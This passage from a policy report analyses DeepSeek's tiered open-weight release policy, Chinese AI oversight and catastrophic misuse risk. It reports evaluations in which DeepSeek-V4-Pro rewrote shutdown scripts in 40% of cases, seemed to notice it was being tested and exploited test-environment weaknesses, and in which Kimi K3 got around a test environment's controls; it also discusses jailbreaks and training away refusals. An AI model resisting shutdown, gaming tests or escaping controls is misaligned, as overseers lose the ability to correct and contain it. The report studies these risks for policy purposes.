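The argument fails if the strongest open-weight model is too dangerous. Any weaker model would still count as L1, so DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even if it had also crossed the red line. Several companies following the same policy could also raise the limit together, because each release would make the next one look ordinary. DeepSeek's record of cumulative risk might reveal this problem, but the L1 conditions don't oblige the company to stop.

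A weaker model can also add risk by being cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on the same simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make 38 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with GLM-5.2. The DeepSeek model performed worse, so the extra attempts might not help against a hard target, but they could help against thousands of easy ones.

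The upper boundary moves too. If American companies release much stronger models, a Chinese model that was L3 becomes L2. If they keep their best models for internal use, the public frontier rises more slowly and DeepSeek's policy is stricter than it would otherwise be.

The choice of test can also decide the tier. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model released five months earlier, on 70 short hacking tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was released. CAISI put V4-Pro's general abilities about eight months behind the frontier. None of these results would make V4-Pro an L3 model, but DeepSeek could get a lower tier for a model near a boundary by choosing a different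 test.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro with and without filters

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to assess the August version of V4-Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared in November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. The two organisations agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

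The evaluators compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested it in DeepSeek's four risk areas, treating chemistry and biology separately, and measured its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They ran the tests with and without additional guardrails, which are filters that a downloaded copy would lack.

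V4-Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in every area. It could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and could help people solve laboratory problems or interpret DNA and protein sequences. It knew a lot of chemistry but was not among the strongest models on hazardous compounds.

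The guardrails made a large difference to its behaviour:

- Without them, the model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases. With them, it did so in 12%.
- Jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area.
- Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

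With guardrails on, V4-Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. But someone who downloads it gets a model noticeably less safe than DeepSeek's own service, most of all in biology, one of the areas where Concordia AI was most concerned about misuse.

The shutdown figures may not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use, because on that test and some others the evaluators often saw signs that it had recognised it was being tested. It also sometimes searched for the answer or exploited a weakness in the test environment instead of solving the problem. Even so, the results are not isolated, since AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had already reported in October that, according to a Chinese AI safety group, DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software.

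If DeepSeek's policy had been in force in August, V4-Pro would probably have been rated L1 in all four areas, because it trailed the best open models. It would then have needed only the ordinary safety assessment before release, despite the 40% figure. That result reflects what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, so a tier based on comparing abilities would miss it. The ordinary assessment might catch it, but DeepSeek would decide whether it mattered.

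Concordia AI also published its findings about three months after the weights, too late to influence the decision to release them. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out before the model's weights because Moonshot waited eleven days after launch to publish the weights. The phased release that DeepSeek has to consider at L2 could also give outside testers time to report before the weights are published, particularly if DeepSeek waited for their results.

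Testing without filters still doesn't show the worst that someone could do with a model. Concordia AI had access only through an API, so it tested the weights as DeepSeek had trained them, with the model's refusals in place. Someone could train those refusals away, as Perplexity did with the political ones in R1 1776. In a stricter assessment, testers would retrain a copy in a secure setting to remove its refusals, then measure how much it could help with catastrophic misuse.

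### Who checks DeepSeek's judgement

Outsiders are least able to check the most important decision, which is whether an L3 model has a safety margin. DeepSeek has to document the margin internally, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analysis. The model card will give the main conclusions and the reasons for release, but may not show how close the model came to a red line.

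DeepSeek also chooses who makes the decision, drawing the committee's members from its own teams, including product and operations, which may want a release to go ahead. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams running safety evaluations must be independent of those managing releases. This should make it harder for someone with a launch deadline to alter a test, but the company still has an interest in the outcome. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial goals.

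A regulator could provide the missing check, but the existing rules give it little basis for doing so. The filing process tests mainly for prohibited content, and the draft export controls do not require proof that a model has passed a safety assessment. If DeepSeek ignored its policy and published an L3 model with no margin, that alone would not appear to break any Chinese rule.

The policy is still a substantial improvement on earlier practice. In September 2025, Digitimes, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated frontier risks but released no details. Experts said Chinese companies kept such information private partly to protect market confidence. Fourteen months later, an evaluator that DeepSeek had paid publicly reported that DeepSeek's model often rewrote shutdown scripts.

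DeepSeek has also made public commitments that outsiders can check. If it releases a model without the promised model card, or one that independent testers rank among the most capable at hacking, people can ask how it justified the decision. The company could lose customers or face questions from officials. These consequences are weaker than a legal penalty, but DeepSeek took on the obligation while reaffirming that it would keep publishing weights. A ban on every risky release would be safer in principle but easier to abandon under competitive pressure.

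### Safeguards that still work after a download

For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prioritize safeguards that keep working after release. Few safeguards do, because most depend on controlling access to the model.

| Safeguard | On DeepSeek's own service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | Works | Absent unless the operator adds its own |
| Monitoring and account bans | Works | DeepSeek cannot use it |
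| Licence and acceptable-use terms | DeepSeek can cut off violators | Depends on users obeying or a court enforcing them |
| Refusals from post-training | Works, though jailbreaks can get past it | Present until someone trains it away |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training data | Works | Still works, and is much harder to undo |

程 reports that DeepSeek's licences and terms of use will cover the harms in the policy. But the MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for R1 and V4, does not restrict what people use a model for. DeepSeek would have to add terms or choose another licence, and someone planning a chemical attack would probably ignore the restrictions.

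Refusals remain in a model after it is downloaded and can stop casual misuse, but a determined user can train them away. AISI encountered few refusals in its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mostly ones that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, but these refusals did not prevent the evaluation.

If dangerous text is removed before pretraining, the model never learns the information, so later training cannot bring it out as it did the political information R1 had withheld. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The models strongly resisted attempts to put the knowledge back, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They were more than ten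 times as resistant as models protected only by post-training methods, which had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The filtering did not measurably harm the models' unrelated abilities.

Filtering has serious limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information supplied from outside, for example through a search tool. Their models were also much smaller than V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. A much larger model might be able to infer some of the removed information from the ordinary science left in the data.

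Filtering training data is also harder to apply to hacking. A developer can leave out specialised papers on making a biological virus more dangerous and still have a useful assistant. But a model that writes good software has to understand how software fails, so removing everything useful to an attacker would also remove much of what makes the model useful to programmers. This is a problem for DeepSeek's policy, because open models are catching up with closed ones at hacking. AISI put the gap at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

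Timing is another difficulty, because developers have to filter the data before pretraining, the most expensive stage, but learn a model's tier only after building it. If a finished model turned out to be L3 in biology, DeepSeek would have to pretrain it again to get the full benefit of filtering. It would be tempted to add refusals or try to remove the knowledge afterwards, which is cheaper but less reliable. Moonshot's reduction of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability is reassuring only if Moonshot removed the ability from the weights and did not just train the model to refuse.

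DeepSeek already filters its pretraining text, but 程 does not report that this filtering removes information useful for biological weapons. Concordia AI's results suggest that the August version of V4-Pro had learned a lot of biology and chemistry, though a good filter would leave in much of this knowledge because it has legitimate uses.

### Harmful manipulation and political speech

DeepSeek's four risk areas do not include political content, so a model could answer every question about Tiananmen, Tibet and Xi Jinping frankly and still be L1 in all four areas. When DeepSeek tests weights without filters, it checks whether the model will help with attacks and weapons, not whether it still refuses political questions.

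Harmful manipulation is the risk closest to politics. Using a model to run thousands of fake accounts that push voters towards a candidate would fit 刘's description of large-scale influence on beliefs, and so would using such accounts to support the Chinese government. A truthful answer to one person's question about 1989 would not fit, because it isn't deceptive and reaches only one person.

Concordia AI's tests followed this narrower meaning. They measured whether V4-Pro could manipulate people covertly and whether it avoided persuading them on harmful topics, not whether it agreed with the Communist Party. The August model was worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor because its attempts were easier to spot. It was also much more likely to avoid harmful persuasion, though still less likely than the other models.

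The word "harmful" could be read more broadly. Chinese officials already treat content that could mobilise the public as a security matter, and if a model wrote a thousand versions of a persuasive essay against one-party rule, they might call that manipulation. DeepSeek could in principle hold back a model for that reason. But this would be a strange use of the tiers, which compare a model's power to manipulate with that of its rivals. An uncensored derivative will discuss more subjects than the original, but that alone doesn't make it better at persuasion.

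## What tolerance of uncensored models implies for catastrophic misuse

Beijing's tolerance of uncensored copies of R1 could support three different predictions about models that might help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. One is that a government that tolerated lapses in political censorship will tolerate other dangers too. Another is that a state with so much power over its companies can stop a dangerous release whenever it wants. The third is that only control before publication will work, because users can remove refusals of dangerous requests in the same way as political ones.

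Commentators have defended parts of each argument, but none has set out any of them in full, so the numbered premises below are reconstructions. Judgements without a named source are this report's own analysis.

### Laxity

1. Political content is one of Beijing's main concerns about AI.
2. Beijing let it slip by allowing companies to publish models that others then uncensored.
3. Catastrophic misuse concerns Beijing less.
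4. Beijing will therefore let dangerous models slip too.

The closest published argument doesn't involve politics. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim pointed out that DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in late 2025 without mentioning any safety tests. He thought this raised questions about whether China takes AI safety as seriously as some people say.

There is good evidence that political content matters greatly to Beijing. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, listed six major AI risks in the CAC's journal. The first was a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

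The argument's first flaw is the claim that Beijing neglected this concern. Chen was worried about hostile forces using AI to fabricate political rumours cheaply and in bulk, and to stir up confrontation. Someone in Ohio who asks R1 1776 about Tiananmen is doing neither. The content rules never covered that conversation, so Beijing did not relax them by allowing it. It would be a lapse if regulators let an uncensored derivative serve the Chinese public for months, but they have acted against public services in China for much smaller faults, such as missing labels.

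Beijing did accept some political risk. A group abroad could use an uncensored model to write rumours in Chinese and try to spread them on Chinese platforms, which is close to what Chen describes. But the group could also use an American model, so the Chinese release adds little to that risk.

Catastrophic misuse is also probably not a lesser concern. The two kinds of harm differ in ways that matter to a government that cares mostly about what happens inside its borders.

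| | Political speech from an uncensored model | Cyberattack or biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need a large Chinese audience? | Yes, to threaten the party | No |
| Can a user abroad cause harm in China? | Only by getting content onto platforms that Chinese people use | Yes, directly |
| What can the state do after the model is out? | Delete posts, close accounts, punish the people who posted | Repair software, contain an outbreak, look for the culprits |
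| Can it reverse the harm? | Often, if it acts before many people have read the post | Often not |
| Is the information available elsewhere? | Yes, in books and on foreign websites | In part, but using it takes skill |

A pathogen released in another country could reach China within weeks, and deleting online content would not stop it. Chen also listed cyberattacks, writing that AI was "drastically lowering the technical barriers and costs" of launching them, with serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He named political security first, but that doesn't mean he would tolerate an attack on the power grid.

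Chinese researchers have raised similar concerns. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes a statement that leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed in London in April. The statement warned that if current trends continue, non-state groups with limited technical ability could acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. A month earlier, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of papers on the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. One of the papers covers measures a government can take at home. These researchers are not regulators, but officials are almost certainly aware of the problem.

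However, an official who fears AI-driven hacking won't necessarily want to restrict Chinese models, and could see their open weights as part of the defence. Chen's two examples, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, were both American, and he criticised "closed-source ecosystems".

The argument that Chinese oversight is lax is stronger when it rests on how officials have treated dangerous capabilities rather than on R1 1776. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026), one contributor observed that the government did not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 after the Mythos announcement without any sign of close scrutiny. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models it was compared with.

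This is direct evidence of a gap in supervision, but it comes from models that trailed the frontier. Hashim thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested it privately. Officials who don't check weak models might still stop a strong one, but they would first have to find out that it was strong.

### Capacity

1. The Chinese state has a filing system, a registration system and great informal power over AI companies.
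2. It can therefore stop a release quickly.
3. It will recognise a dangerous model before the company publishes it.
4. Dangerous weights will therefore not get out.

Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, takes a similar view. He argues that when a Chinese company builds a model as powerful as Mythos, the question will be how little Beijing needs to add to its existing compliance framework, not whether it can control the model.

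The formal part of that framework applies to services. An analysis in Lawfare calls registration a "survival condition" in the Chinese market, but a developer that lost access to that market could still upload a model to Hugging Face. Informal power would probably prevent the upload, since a developer whose staff and investors are in China would be unlikely to ignore a call from the CAC. The notes to a ChinaTalk podcast with Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and the writer Kevin Xu describe releasing a frontier model without warning the authorities as "very bold and self-destructive behavior".

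So Beijing can very likely stop a release if it decides to, but it is less certain that officials will recognise the danger in time. The filing tests cover political content in detail but don't require any questions about hacking or pathogens. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and envisage independent testing of open models. But commissioning an assessment is optional, so regulators can't rely on having one.

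Officials could instead learn about a dangerous model from its developer. One ChinaTalk contributor expects companies to seek informal approval for such a model, because they would fear a crackdown if they released it too hastily. Another points out that everyone with enough technical expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. A company that hopes to release a model soon may make an ambiguous test result sound less worrying than an outsider would.

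Sometimes the developer won't know either. Hashim gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model. People discovered only after its release that it could generate child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate. Kimi K3 is a more recent case. Moonshot published its weights in July, and the Straits Times reports that in August the model got around the controls of a British AI Security Institute test environment.

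A model can also become more dangerous after publication without any change to its weights. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist quoted in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), attributes much of the danger to the "harness", the software that lets a model act as an agent by giving it files, tools and the ability to run code. A model might fail a hacking test in July and pass it in December because somebody has written a better harness, so even an honest test before release would have missed the later ability.

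The American lead should give officials some warning. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that lag for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. The low end of AISI's range for slightly older models was four months.

Beijing's useful warning is shorter than the lag between American and Chinese models, because outsiders need time to establish that a new American model is dangerous. If that takes two months, a six-month lag leaves Beijing four months before a Chinese company has something similar, and a four-month lag leaves it two.

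Beijing already had one such warning when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. By early December, Chinese ministries had drafted export controls, but no state rule appeared to require a hacking test before publication, though officials may have preferred to deal with companies privately. Those eight months are longer than any of these estimates of the lag. Officials may not have much longer to introduce a general check. The podcast notes cite two forecasts for a Chinese model in the Mythos class, one from a Zhipu co-founder for the end of 2026 and one from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, for February 2027.

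ChinaTalk's contributors disagreed about whether the company would then publish the weights as usual, or whether the state would give ministries and trusted companies access first or keep the model secret. Three contributors put the chance of ordinary publication at 20%, 35% and 45%. A fourth thought secrecy the most likely outcome, at 45%. These are informed guesses from July, before Moonshot had published K3's weights.

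Once a model's weights are out, the state's power over its developer is of little use. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers lose control, but only at the right chokepoints. For a very large model, those might be the cloud companies with enough hardware to run it. Beijing could give orders to the Chinese companies but would need other governments' help with the rest. It could also have its own security teams use the model to look for flaws in Chinese systems before attackers find them.

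Stopping a release is also less useful if a rival has already published a similar model. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors. A Chinese ban would have the same limitation if it came after the release of an equally capable foreign model.

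The capacity argument is therefore stronger for the second dangerous model than for the first. In ChinaTalk's scenario for ordinary publication, a fictional Zhipu model spreads around the world before anyone understands what it can do. Officials then treat it as the limit for unsupervised releases and begin to check later models for hacking ability as well as politics.

### Technique

1. Users removed R1's trained-in censorship with far less data than DeepSeek needed to make the model.
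2. Refusals of dangerous requests are also tendencies that developers train into the weights.
3. Users can therefore remove those refusals too.
4. Control must therefore come before publication.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however robust they are. Hashim calls removing safeguards "trivial", which is fair for small models but too strong for one as large as R1.

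The analogy between the two kinds of refusal is weaker for the knowledge they block. Removing a refusal gives the user access only to what the model can already do. R1 could describe the Tiananmen crackdown because foreign books, news reports and websites cover it extensively. Expertise in making a biological weapon is rarer and more scattered, and some of it is practical skill that people never write down. If a developer has also kept the most dangerous texts out of training, as experiments on small models suggest it can, someone who trains away the refusals may gain little dangerous knowledge.

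A reader who asks a model a political question, such as what happened in 1989, also needs only the answer, and can check it with a web search. A novice trying to make a pathogen, however, would still need equipment, materials and manual skill, and might not notice a serious error in the model's instructions.

Small losses of ability also matter more in long tasks. Perplexity's retraining made R1 worse at some tests, which hardly affects a short answer about Tibet. But in a cyberattack with 32 steps, a model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time and cannot retry completes the attack with probability 0.98³², or about 52%. If careless retraining to remove refusals lowers its success at each step to 96%, the probability of completing the attack roughly halves, to about 27%. Microsoft's version of R1 showed that better retraining avoids this loss, so it hinders attackers but is not a reliable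 defence.

The analogy understates the danger from hacking. The published versions of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did not refuse to work on attacks, so nobody needed to retrain them first. Filtering the training data also helps less with hacking than with biology.

The conclusion about timing still holds despite these objections, but "before publication" has to cover the choice of training data months earlier as well as the final decision to release. Some protection can also come from outside the model. In July 2026, *敲响警钟* (沈, 2026) described tests by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University, which found that AI agents were lowering the expertise needed for risky biological work. The researchers wanted developers to assess such abilities before deployment. They also asked for better screening by companies that make DNA to order, which doesn't depend on whether a model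 still refuses harmful requests.

### Three hard cases

R1 1776 is a poor test of these arguments because it was politically sensitive but not especially dangerous. The three hypothetical models below separate political sensitivity from danger. The official responses are inferences from current rules and drafts.

**A small model useful to dissidents.** Suppose someone publishes an uncensored derivative with 8 billion parameters that runs offline on a laptop and writes persuasive political essays in Chinese, each in hundreds of versions. The export draft would not cover it, because it is far too small and far outside the top ten. The response inside China would probably be quick and harsh, aimed at the libraries hosting the file and the accounts posting the essays. That would keep most of the essays from reaching a large audience, even though copies of the model would remain on laptops.

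The laxity argument fails in this case because Beijing tolerates uncensored models only until they reach a Chinese audience. The technique argument is right that the political limits will be removed, but control of the platforms matters more. The model might cause the party some trouble, but it adds almost nothing to the risk of mass harm, so the official response would be far stronger than any catastrophic danger warrants.

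Suppose a Chinese company finishes a model with 2.5 trillion parameters that fully complies with the political rules and can break into well-defended networks without human help. Under the draft, it would need an export licence because of its size, but the ministry has promised to grant licences for open release automatically. Officials might approve it as a triumph of Chinese engineering unless somebody told them what it could do.

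If they did know, they would probably intervene. One ChinaTalk contributor argues that openness brings the government diffuse benefits, such as good publicity, while the harm would fall on the security establishment, which does not want to share hacking tools with its enemies. Another contributor describes the cybersecurity of China's state-owned companies as notoriously poor, which would make the country an easy target.

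More people may be able to exploit such a model than its size implies, since attackers can rent the hardware and don't all need the expertise of a national spy agency. Martin describes an Anthropic report on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. If the group had used downloaded weights, no developer would have seen what it was doing.

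Stopping the release would reduce this risk by keeping the weights from criminals, but it might create another. In ChinaTalk's secrecy scenario, the Chinese government keeps the model for itself and uses it to attack less prepared countries.

**A biology model with perfect political compliance.** Suppose a university spin-off publishes a 30-billion-parameter model trained on a large collection of specialised biology papers. The model gives the approved answer to every political question and politely refuses anything about weapons. It is also very good at solving laboratory problems.

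Existing controls would almost certainly miss this model. It has 1.5% of the parameters needed to meet the draft's size threshold, and it would not reach the top ten in a general ranking. If the company offered a public chatbot, the model could easily pass the filing tests. Its clean political record might even reassure officials, although that record doesn't measure its virology capabilities.

Yet this could be the most dangerous of the three. A small group could afford to retrain a model of this size, so its refusals offer little protection. Leaving dangerous papers out of the training data would help, but a company selling expertise in biology may want to keep them in. Tests like those DeepSeek now plans for each risk area could catch the problem, but DeepSeek's policy doesn't apply to a university spin-off. The laxity argument correctly predicts that Beijing would let the model out, but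 the reason would be that officials hadn't looked for the danger, not that they had weighed and accepted it.

| Model | Likely response under current rules and drafts | Risk of mass harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small, useful to dissidents | Strong inside China, none abroad | Very low |
| Large, strong at cyberattack | Strong if officials know, automatic approval if they don't | High |
| Small, expert in biology, politically compliant | Probably none | Uncertain, possibly the highest |

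### Observations that would help to decide

Future events could support one of these arguments over the others. Some would be much more informative than another year of ordinary releases.

- The best evidence for laxity would be a case in which officials tested a model, learned that it could cause serious harm and allowed its release anyway. Ignorance could not explain that decision. A final export catalogue that kept automatic licences for systems known to be strong at attack would point the same way.
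- The best evidence for capacity would be a release that officials stopped after testing the model and before any incident. Compulsory filing tests for hacking and biology, with pass marks, would also count, because officials would no longer depend on a developer's candour.
- If foreign testers were the first to discover a dangerous ability in a Chinese model, and did so after its publication, the capacity argument would look much weaker.
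- Independent testers could check the technique argument by retraining published models to remove their refusals. It would gain support if this regularly uncovered dangerous expertise. If the testers recovered little from a very large model whose developer had filtered its training data, the comparison with political censorship would fail where it matters most.

A company might keep its best model closed to earn more money, so a missing release doesn't prove that the state intervened. A steady run of releases doesn't prove that the state never intervenes, either. One of ChinaTalk's contributors expects Beijing and the companies to negotiate over the most capable models largely out of sight. If so, outsiders would learn about few of the models that officials stopped.
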